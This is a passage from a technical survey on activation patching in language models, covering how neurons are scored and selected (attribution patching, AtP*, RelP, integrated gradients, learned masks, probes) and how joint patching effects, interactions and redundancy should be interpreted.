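total loss = DAS loss + ε × ½(‖ĥ − t‖² − cosine similarity of ĥ and t)

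In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small ε reduced the distance from the natural distribution without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. In a small synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained on a modified penalty alone, and the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that were not in the training data. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

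The penalty adjusts a trained direction, so it does not apply when the patch consists of whole neurons. Grant and colleagues' other suggestions still apply. An experimenter can measure how far the patched activations lie from those of real prompts, check whether the patch switches on later units that are silent in both unpatched runs, and repeat the patch in several contexts to see whether the effect holds.

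## Ranking neurons and selecting a set

Most studies score each neuron and keep those with the highest scores. The obvious score is the indirect effect of patching the neuron alone, but measuring it takes a separate forward pass for every neuron. Researchers have therefore developed faster estimates, most of which use gradients, as well as methods that learn the whole set at once.

### The cost of patching every neuron

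GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 hidden neurons each, or 307,200 neurons at every token position. Patching each neuron separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 30.7 million forward passes. At 100 passes a second, that is three and a half days for one pair of prompts and almost three years for 300 pairs. Larger models need more passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons across the positions of a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

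All positions before the first changed word have the same activations in both runs, so patching them can't have an effect and they can be skipped. Patching a neuron at all positions at once cuts the 30.7 million passes to 307,200, but the result no longer shows at which word the neuron matters.

### Top-k and greedy selection

Once the scores are available, the simplest way to pick a set is the top-k method, one of two that Vig and colleagues describe:

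1. Patch each neuron alone and record its indirect effect.
2. Sort the neurons by this effect.
3. Keep the first k and patch them together to measure their joint effect.

Greedy selection measures the effects again after each choice:

1. Patch each neuron alone and keep the one with the largest effect.
2. Patch each remaining neuron together with those already kept, and add the one that raises the joint effect the most.
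3. Repeat the second step until the set has k neurons.

The two methods pick the same neurons if the effects simply add up. They differ when neurons duplicate each other's work, as A and B do in this invented example:

| Neurons patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| A | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.0 |
| A and C | 1.5 |

For k = 2, the top-k method picks A and B because they have the largest individual effects. Greedy selection picks A first, then C, because B adds nothing to A. Both methods can miss a pair of neurons that have an effect together but none individually.

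Greedy selection takes almost k times as many passes as the top-k method, which takes one per neuron. Choosing 100 of the 36,864 hidden neurons at one position in GPT-2 small this way would take 3.7 million passes per pair of prompts. Vig and colleagues therefore used greedy selection only for attention heads, and found that patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all of them. For neurons, they used the top-k method and added 96 neurons at a time.

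Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value if adding an element never lowers the total and each addition brings diminishing returns. Vig and colleagues point out that patching effects meet neither condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the patch with a linear estimate. The gradient of the outcome measure Y with respect to a neuron's activation z is the change in Y per unit of change in z. Multiplying it by the difference in activation between the two prompts gives an estimate of the neuron's indirect effect:

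Attribution score = (z on the clean prompt − z on the corrupted prompt) × ∂Y/∂z

A gradient from the clean run estimates the noising effect, and one from the corrupted run estimates the denoising effect. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all neurons, so the ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so ranking the neurons in the GPT-2 XL example takes the equivalent of about four forward passes instead of 30.7 million.

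As with exact patching, a neuron scores 0 if its activation is the same on both prompts. It also scores 0 if its activation changes a lot but the change affects nothing later in the network.

The estimate is good only if the outcome measure changes roughly in a straight line between the two activations. Suppose that neuron A affects the logit difference only through a later unit with a sigmoid function:

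Y = 4σ(z − 2), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Let A's activation be 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising A lowers Y from 4.00 to 0.48, an effect of 3.52. But the sigmoid is saturated at z = 10, where the slope of Y is only 0.0013, so A's attribution score is 10 × 0.0013, or about 0.013. A neuron with a true effect of 0.5 and a linear path to the output would rank far above A.

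In this example, a gradient from the corrupted run would have revealed the error. The slope at z = 0 is 0.42, which gives a score of 4.2. Scoring the neurons in both directions takes only one more backward pass, and a large difference between a neuron's two scores is a sign that the linear estimate has failed.

Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which exact patching can then test. It works better for small components than for large ones such as the whole residual stream, because a large change is more likely to leave the range where the model is nearly linear. The method is therefore well suited to single neurons. Kramár and colleagues advise using the neuron's activation after the nonlinearity, because this removes one source of curvature.

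### AtP\* and a bound on the missed neurons

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, then patched them one at a time in that order to measure their actual effects, a step they call verification. Large underestimates are the serious errors, because verification exposes any estimate that is too high but nobody checks a neuron near the bottom of the list. Attribution patching found the most important neurons with fewer forward passes than any alternative they tried, such as patching neurons in blocks or in random subsets. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

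Their corrected method, AtP\*, addresses two causes of missed components. One is saturation in attention, where the softmax is nearly flat once a head gives almost all its weight to one token. For each patched query or key (the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights), AtP\* recomputes the weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. This correction doesn't change the scores of MLP neurons.

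The other cause is cancellation, which does affect neurons. A neuron can influence the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers. Suppose the direct part is 2.0 and the indirect part is −1.8, so the neuron's total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

AtP\* reduces this risk with a procedure called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the absolute values of the resulting scores:

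GradDrop score = (|score without layer 1| + … + |score without layer L|) / (L − 1)

The sum has L terms, but the divisor is L − 1 because blocking a neuron's own layer always gives a score of 0. If the indirect part in the example passes through a single later layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer gives a score of 2.0. Blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives 0.02. The combined score is (2.0 + 34 × 0.02)/35, or about 0.077. This is still too low, but it is almost four times the original estimate, so the neuron is more likely to rank high enough to be verified.

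In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The benefit shrinks when scores are averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for single prompt pairs, but plain attribution patching for neurons over a larger set of prompts. They average the absolute values of the scores, so a neuron that raises the outcome on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half still gets a high score.

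No correction guarantees that the list is complete, so Kramár and colleagues put an upper bound on the effect of any neuron outside the top K. They patch many random subsets of neurons and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given neuron with the average for those that don't. If the averages are 1.30 and 1.10, the neuron's estimated effect is 0.20. With a standard error of 0.05 and a large sample, one can be 99% confident that the true effect is below 0.20 + 2.33 × 0.05, or about 0.32. The bound is the largest such value among the neurons outside the top K. The calculation assumes that effects approximately add up within a subset, so strong interactions between neurons can make it wrong.

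### Integrated gradients

Another remedy for saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the two activations, instead of only at one end. Integrated gradients moves the activation in steps from its value on the corrupted prompt to its value on the clean prompt, and averages the gradients:

Score = (z on the clean prompt − z on the corrupted prompt) × average of ∂Y/∂z over the steps

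For neuron A above, ten steps increase z from 1 to 10 in increments of 1. The average slope is 0.329, so the score is 3.29, close to the true effect of 3.52. Using more steps would bring the score closer.

Moving one neuron at a time would make the score approach the exact effect, but it would take more computation than patching the neuron. The method saves time only by moving many neurons in the same passes, and then each neuron's gradient also depends on how the others have moved. Marks and colleagues move the activations directly. Another version gradually blends one prompt's input into the other's, and the activations change as the input does. Arora and colleagues note that this version multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a steady rate during the blending.

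### RelP

Relevance patching, or RelP, uses the same formula as attribution patching but changes how the backward pass computes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the idea from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. Arora and colleagues developed the same technique at about the same time and adopted the name. The forward pass stays as it is. The backward pass treats part of each nonlinear operation as a constant, so that what remains is linear:

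| Operation | What it computes | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the vector divided by a measure of its size | holds the divisor constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | x σ(x) | holds σ(x) constant |
| Attention | a weighted average of vectors | holds the weights constant |
| Gated MLP | a product of two projections | halves the gradient |

SiLU, the nonlinearity in Llama models, shows why this can help. It reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28, where its slope is 0, so attribution patching would predict no change in its output if x moved to 0. RelP holds σ(x) at its current value of 0.218 and correctly predicts a change of 0.28. RelP is always exact for a move to 0, because it uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. It can be far off for other moves. If x goes from −3 to 5, the output rises by 5.1, but RelP predicts a rise of 0.4.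 Attribution patching is even further off, predicting a fall of 0.7.

Halving the gradients prevents double counting. If two projections have the values 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 3 × 2 for one and 2 × 3 for the other, a total of 12. With the gradients halved, the contributions add up to 6.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. Each estimate is a sum over all the coordinates of a layer's output, so the low correlation for attribution patching doesn't show that it would do as badly on single hidden neurons.

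### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested how few neurons can account for a behaviour once the units and the ranking method are well chosen. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates from Marks and colleagues:

| Template | Prompt | Correct verb | Other verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
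| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

The other prompt in each pair changes the number of the subject, for example from "The parents" to "The parent". The outcome measure is the logit difference between the two verb forms. Arora and colleagues counted each neuron at each token position as a separate candidate, which gives about 2.75 million candidates on a six-token prompt. For each template, they scored all candidates on 300 pairs, kept the k with the highest scores, and used mean ablation to measure faithfulness and completeness on 40 held-out pairs.

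An initial comparison used integrated gradients to score hidden MLP activations and MLP outputs. Circuits built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of the same quality built from MLP outputs. This is partly because a few hidden activations score much higher than the rest, so a short list captures most of the effect. The top hidden activations also come from layers throughout the model, while the top MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two layers.

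Circuits of hidden neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons reached nearly ideal faithfulness and completeness, and computing the scores took one backward pass instead of ten. With autoencoder features, RelP slightly improved the results for MLP outputs but did not improve those for the residual stream.

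Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoder features because they are already part of the model. An autoencoder has to be trained separately and reproduces the activations only approximately, so Arora and colleagues allowed the circuit to include its error as an extra component. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the error components of the residual stream in Pythia-70M, the circuit's performance collapsed.

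In the same study of Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP and needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, but only about 100 autoencoder features to account for most of it. This seems to contradict the result for Llama, probably in large part because the studies counted different units as neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues followed the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues note that earlier work of this kind used MLP outputs as neurons. The models also differ greatly in size.

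The finding about units also holds in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where hidden activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did and came close to autoencoder features. It also holds when no second prompt is available. Arora and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with each neuron's full activation in place of the difference between prompts, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients.

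The selected neurons respond to features relevant to the task. In a 500-neuron circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the noun and the following preposition are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. The neurons at the last word are in late layers and respond to the number of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17, for instance, fires on plural nouns in several languages. But the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism, because the ablation replaced only the MLP neurons outside the set. The attention heads, which have to carry the subject's number to the last word, kept working normally.

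### Learned masks

Ranking considers one neuron at a time. An alternative is to search for the whole set by gradient descent. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learn a mask m with one entry per neuron, 1 if the neuron is in the set and 0 if not. They also learn a replacement value b for each neuron:

new activation = (1 − m) × original activation + m × b

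Training lowers the probability of the model's predicted word relative to an alternative, such as the other form of a verb. A penalty on the number of entries equal to 1 keeps the set small, and another discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Gradient descent can't directly adjust a choice between 0 and 1, so during training each entry is drawn at random from the Hard Concrete distribution, which can give any value from 0 to 1 but often gives exactly 0 or 1.

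De Cao and colleagues tested this on an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a hidden state. Its 1,300 hidden units form about 118 billion possible sets of four, too many to try them all. The learned mask reversed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs in 88.8% of cases, using 5 units on average. It reversed the choice between "he" and "she" in 95.8% of cases, using an average of 5.7 units. In a comparison, the mask took half an hour to learn and selected 4.3 units, while REINFORCE, a standard method for learning discrete choices, took 3.6 hours and selected 6 units with slightly lower accuracy.

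These results are limited evidence about mediation in transformers. The experiments didn't include a transformer, which would have hundreds of times as many candidates. The replacement values are also trained to change the answer, so the units may never take those values on a real prompt. The mask therefore finds units that can control the answer, but they may not be the units that normally determine it. Fixing b to the activation on the other prompt would bring the method closer to mediation analysis, because only the choice of neurons would then be learned.

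The selected units can also change from run to run. When De Cao and colleagues intervened at every word and repeated the training 25 times, three units appeared in every run, but three others appeared in only 32%, 44% and 56% of runs.

### Selection by probes

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced a method for ranking neurons with a probe, in which neurons with large weights in the probe count as important for the property. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the method to transformers and added a penalty called elastic net, which lets the probe rely on single neurons as well as groups of related ones.

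Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three rankings of the 768 coordinates of a word's representation in multilingual BERT:

- Linear sorts neurons by their weights in a linear classifier.
- Gaussian adds one neuron at a time, choosing whichever most improves a classifier that assumes normally distributed activations.
- Probeless uses no classifier and sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, singular and plural words.

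Earlier studies had judged a ranking by how well its own classifier performed with only the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov combined each ranking with both classifiers and found that this test does not separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier. As expected, in almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, every ranking beat a random order, which in turn beat every reversed ranking. In many others, one classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the other did with its own top neurons. The Gaussian classifier tended to memorise which words belonged to which class, so it could score well with poor neurons.

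They also tested which neurons the model uses, which matters more for mediation. They changed the activations of the top neurons from each ranking and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The model used the neurons selected by the Probeless ranking more than those selected by the two classifiers, although the Probeless ranking was not the best at predicting the property. The neurons that encode a property overlap with those the model uses for it, but they are not the same.

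This is probably because probes measure only how an activation varies with the property, which corresponds to the first factor in the attribution score. They don't measure the gradient, so they don't show whether the activation affects later layers. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, neuron 1 always equals the input but has no connection to the output. A probe for the input would rank it first, although its attribution score is 0. Researchers can use probes to find candidates when no suitable outcome measure exists, but they still need to patch those candidates.

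### Choosing the size of the set

The simplest cut-off for a ranking is a fixed number of neurons. This makes studies easy to compare, but the number may be too large for one behaviour and too small for another. A threshold on the score lets the number of neurons vary with the prompt. When Arora and colleagues traced how a version of Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five answers, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The 0.5% threshold is arbitrary, however, and many neurons just below it could together matter more than a few above it.

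It is more informative to measure the effect at several sizes. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, did this for one-digit addition and subtraction in Llama-7B. Patching each of the model's 352,256 neurons was impractical, so they scored a neuron by how much adding its output to the residual stream raises the log probability of the answer. They then ranked neurons by how far this score fell when they disabled an attention head that is important for arithmetic. They ablated either the top neurons or all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31:

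| Neurons selected | Accuracy lost without them | Accuracy lost without the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |

The gains become smaller after the first 20 neurons, but the table has no natural cut-off. Ten neurons are enough to disrupt most answers, but about 50 are needed to preserve more than 90% of the accuracy. A sensible rule is to set the required faithfulness and completeness in advance and take the smallest set that reaches both. Yu and Ananiadou's score ignores any effect a neuron has through later layers or from earlier words, so their counts apply only to neurons that act directly on the answer.

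### Separate prompts for selection and testing

When the highest-scoring neurons are picked from a large number, some of their scores will be high by luck. Suppose that none of the 36,864 hidden neurons at one position in GPT-2 small has any effect on average over all possible prompts. In a sample of prompts, the measured averages will still vary around 0, say with a standard deviation of 0.01 logits. If they follow a normal distribution, the 100 highest will average about 0.031 and add up to an apparent effect of 3.1 logits, as large as many real ones. On new prompts, the expected effect of the same 100 neurons is 0.

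Using more prompts reduces the role of luck in the selection but doesn't remove it, so the final effect has to be measured on prompts that weren't used for selection. Arora and colleagues do this for the ranking by splitting their data into sets of 300 and 40 pairs. The size of the set, k, also has to be chosen on separate prompts, because someone who tries many values of k on the held-out prompts and reports the best result has used those prompts for selection too. The safest design has three groups of prompts: one to rank the neurons, one to choose k, and one to measure the final effect.

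Yu and Ananiadou selected neurons separately for each sum and tested them on the same sum. Their table therefore shows that each answer depends on a small number of late neurons, but not that any fixed set of 50 neurons handles addition and subtraction in general. Showing that would require choosing the set on some sums and testing it on others.

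## Patching the selected neurons together: how the measured effect changes

A ranking scores neurons one at a time, but the claim that a set of neurons mediates a behaviour is about their joint effect, which the experimenter measures by patching the whole set in a single run. The joint effect can be many times larger than the sum of the single effects, or much smaller. This is sometimes because the neurons depend on each other and sometimes only because of the outcome measure.

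### The curve of joint effect against set size

A joint effect is easier to interpret when the experimenter measures it at several set sizes. She patches the top neuron in the ranking, then the top 5, the top 20 and so on, until the set contains every candidate. An invented noising experiment might give these results:

| Neurons patched | Joint effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
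| 5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 4.9 |
| all | 4.0 |

Patching 20 neurons has the same effect as patching all of them, but the others still matter. Patching 80 more raises the effect to 4.9, and adding the last ones lowers it again because, on balance, they have the opposite effect. Ranking neurons by signed effect makes it likely that the effect will rise above its final value, since all the neurons that support the behaviour come before those that oppose it.

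The plateau between 100 and 500 neurons shows that patching the added neurons doesn't change the measured effect once the top 100 are patched. The added neurons may be irrelevant to the behaviour, or they may sit later in the model and pass on changes made by the top 100. In the second case, each could have a large effect when patched alone. If the plateau is far below the total effect, the information also reaches the output by routes outside the set, or other components compensate for the patch.

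The final value depends on the candidates. If they include every coordinate of the representation at the changed word, patching all of them replaces the word and gives the total effect. If they are only MLP neurons, the attention heads still bring in information from the base prompt, and the curve usually ends at a different value. The points in between depend on the ranking. Yavuz avoided this dependence by testing every subset of 12-neuron groups. The effects grew smoothly with subset size, and a scaled sum of the single-neuron effects fitted them well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90, with slopes of about 0.8).

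*Sparse Transformer* plots faithfulness and completeness curves for a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, which favours small circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons are set to zero. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12.

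Zeroing the 11 neurons themselves still left "eat" with 20% of its original probability. When a circuit becomes faithful before it becomes complete, the likely reason is redundancy, meaning that the selected neurons can produce the answer but the rest of the model can also produce it to some extent. The 20% is weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems, because this measure of completeness doesn't subtract what the model would predict with every neuron zeroed, so part of it may come from the attention heads.

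### Reducing the curve to one number

Benchmarks usually reduce each curve to a single score, and the choice of score can determine which method ranks highest. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares two faithfulness curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. On the early curve, even the smallest circuits recover part of the behaviour. The late curve stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the candidates, then rises above 1.

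| Summary | Treatment of overshoot | Early curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | rewards it | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 minus the area between the curve and 1 | penalises it | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Circuit recognition score | ignores it | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on both area measures because they give equal weight to equal ranges of size. The range from 1% to 2% of the candidates counts as much as the range from 50% to 51%, where almost any ranking has already recovered the behaviour. The circuit recognition score caps the curve at 1 and averages it over a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. This is suitable for finding a small set of neurons.

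### The neuron curve in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig and colleagues plotted such a curve for gender bias, patching activations from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt. In GPT-2 small, they had 9,984 coordinates to choose from, 768 in the embedding and 768 in each of the 12 layers. Patching about 400 of them (4%) matched the full effect. Most of the rest added little, and many reduced the effect.

The result is less surprising given that 57% of the selected coordinates came from the embedding and the first layer. The two prompts differ in one word, so every difference between the runs starts in that word's embedding. Copying all 768 embedding coordinates from "man" would be the same as typing "man" and would give exactly the total effect. Copying the most influential coordinates of the first two representations comes close to this. The experiment therefore shows where the word enters the model,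 but much less about how the model turns the word into a preference for "he" or "she".

Some of the selected coordinates may also carry the same information. In a smaller version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that a coordinate's effect often continued at the same index in the next layer, because each layer adds to the values in the residual stream instead of replacing them. Patching both copies should then have little more effect than patching one.

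The concentration of neuron effects in the earliest representations is also partly specific to GPT-2. In five other models, including BERT and RoBERTa, the effects did not drop sharply after the embedding. They declined gradually in most of these models and rose over the first third of the layers in Transformer-XL.

### Synergy or compounding

Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of all neurons with the sum of their single effects. In GPT-2 small, the single effects added up to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons "combine synergistically to compound independent effects".

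The outcome measure could produce such a gap without any synergy, because each effect is a proportional change in a ratio of probabilities, and proportional changes compound. Suppose 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.046, whatever the other neurons do. Each has a single effect of 0.046, and these add up to 4.6. Patched together, they multiply the ratio by 1.046^100, or about 90, which is an effect of about 89. On a natural logarithmic scale, each neuron adds 0.045 and all 100 together add 4.5, so the combined effect equals the sum of the single effects.

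The published figures look very different on that scale. If single effects are small, they are almost the same on the logarithmic scale as on the original one, so their sum can be set roughly against the logarithm of 1 plus the joint effect:

| Version of GPT-2 | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | ln(1 + joint effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
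| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

In GPT-2 small, the joint effect falls from 28 times the sum of the single effects to 1.2 times. In the distilled version, the sum is now larger. In the large and XL versions, the joint effect is still about twice the sum, which could reflect real interaction or come from averaging over prompts. If patching multiplies the ratio by 10 on one prompt and by 1,000 on another, the average effect is 504 and its logarithm is 6.2, but the average change in the logarithm is only 4.6. The last column is therefore too high by an unknown amount. To tell whether the interaction is real, one would have to measure every single and joint effect as a logit difference on each prompt before averaging.

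For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the sum of the single effects was within 11.3% of the joint effect, and inferred that heads work mostly independently. The scale may again explain the contrast with neurons. They tested the heads on different prompts, where the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.22, close to the effect itself, so effects of this size can hardly compound.

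### Interaction with the rest of the model

Changing the scale can remove compounding, but not the cases in which one component's effect really depends on another. The four-run interaction formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues measures this dependence. Take an invented model whose output is Y = (z + b)², where z is the component's contribution and b is the contribution of everything that bypasses it. Let z be 1 on the clean prompt and b be 2, with both 0 on the corrupted prompt:

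| | b clean | b corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| z clean | 9 | 1 |
| z corrupted | 4 | 0 |

Noising z while b stays clean lowers the output from 9 to 4, an effect of 5. Denoising z while b stays corrupted raises it from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which is the noising effect minus the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on how large the interaction can be:

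|Interaction| ≤ ‖δ_z‖ × ‖δ_b‖ × largest curvature of Y

Here δ_z is the change in what the component adds to the residual stream when the prompt changes, and δ_b is the change in everything that bypasses it. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the output changes, and we take its largest value over the region between the four runs. The proof follows the output's slope along z. If the slope is the same whether b is clean or corrupted, both patches have the same effect. Otherwise, the difference in slope builds up over the distance that z moves. In the example, the curvature is 2 everywhere and the distances are 1 and 2, so the bound is 4 and the interaction equals it.

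The same reasoning applies to a single neuron, whose δ_z is the change in its activation times its fixed output vector. A neuron usually moves the residual stream much less than an attention head does, so its interaction is smaller in absolute terms. But for small changes, the neuron's effect also shrinks in proportion to δ_z, so interaction can remain just as large a share of the effect and can still change how neurons rank.

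The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged, or if the output adds their effects. Most transformers compiled from hand-written programs meet one of these conditions, unlike trained models. The bound suggests that researchers can limit interaction in trained models by using prompts that differ as little as possible, which keeps both distances short.

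### Interaction within a set

Patching several neurons adds another source of interaction, because the patched neurons can also depend on each other. For the noising effect, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

Joint effect = sum of the single effects + sum of the cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For two neurons, it is the joint effect minus both single effects. Three neurons have three pairs and one triple, each with its own term. A set of 10 already has 1,013 terms, so nobody can measure them one by one for a set of realistic size. Their sum is easy to get, however, since it is the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects.

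Two small models show how different the gap can be. In each, neurons a and b have activation 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. One model outputs three times the larger activation, and the other outputs three times the smaller:

| | Y = 3 max(a, b) | Y = 3 min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising a alone | 0 | 3 |
| Noising b alone | 0 | 3 |
| Noising both | 3 | 3 |
| Cross-interaction | 3 − 0 − 0 = +3 | 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 |
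| Denoising a alone | 3 | 0 |

A ranking by noising effect leaves out both neurons in the first model, although together they determine the whole output. In the second model, each neuron's single effect equals the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the total.

Denoising scores would make the opposite mistake, so a neuron that scores high in one direction and low in the other is worth testing together with others. Redundant neurons have a negative interaction by the four-run formula and a positive one by the formula for sets. In the first model, for example, neuron a has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 3, so its interaction with the rest of the model is 0 − 3 = −3, but its cross-interaction with b is +3.

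### Evidence from attention heads

Most published measurements of these interactions are of attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head in several models, once by its noising effect and once by its denoising effect. For GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in the number of one noun. On the name task (indirect object identification), it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced every name with an unrelated one. With unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. The pattern fits the bound, since prompts that differ more change both the head and its bypass more. It also suggests that the direction of patching affects results less on subject-verb agreement, the task Arora and colleagues used for neurons in Llama, than on many other tasks.

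The disagreement follows the roles of the heads. With unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, four heads of GPT-2 small had these effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| L8H6 | steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
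| L10H7 | lowers the logit of the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 writes the answer directly, so restoring it helps even when the rest of the model is corrupted. L5H5 and L8H6 only help other heads find the answer, and their signals are of no use on the corrupted prompt because it has no repeated name. A ranking by denoising would therefore miss almost all the heads that detect the repetition.

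These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and the effect varies a great deal from pair to pair. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than its mean.

Noising the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, overshooting the 3.68 drop from noising all 144 heads. The other 118 heads help in the intact model, since noising them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. They push towards the wrong name only after the circuit has lost its clean values, and the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. How one would describe these heads therefore depends on the order of patching, and no single score captures both roles.

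The closest evidence on patching neurons together comes from ablating whole MLP blocks. GPT-2 small was given sentences to complete, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the outcome measure compared later years with earlier ones. Ablating the second MLP block (MLP1) lowered this measure by 0.374, and ablating the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so the two blocks are partly redundant. MLP0 had a negative interaction with each of the next three blocks, meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum, as one would expect if those blocks build on MLP0's output. Since a block's neurons make up its whole output, a set of neurons from several blocks can include both neurons that are redundant with each other and neurons that build on the output of others.

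### Redundancy and self-repair

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to explain two ways duplicated work can escape detection. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, the rocks hit at the same moment and either would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if only one throw is stopped. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's hits nothing, but his would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown.

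Saturation alone can produce overdetermination. Suppose that two neurons each add 6 to the input of a later unit, and that the logit difference is 4σ(input − 3), where σ is the sigmoid function. The logit difference is 4.00 with both neurons active, 3.81 with one and 0.19 with neither. Noising one neuron therefore has an effect of only 0.19, while noising both has an effect of 3.81, about ten times the sum of the single effects. Each neuron looks unimportant when noised alone because the other still brings the unit close to its maximum.

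Mueller notes that researchers had not yet found clear cases of full overdetermination in large language models. The contributions of components that produce the same effect often add up, so each still has a measurable effect of its own. There is better evidence for preemption, usually called self-repair, in which later components change their behaviour after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

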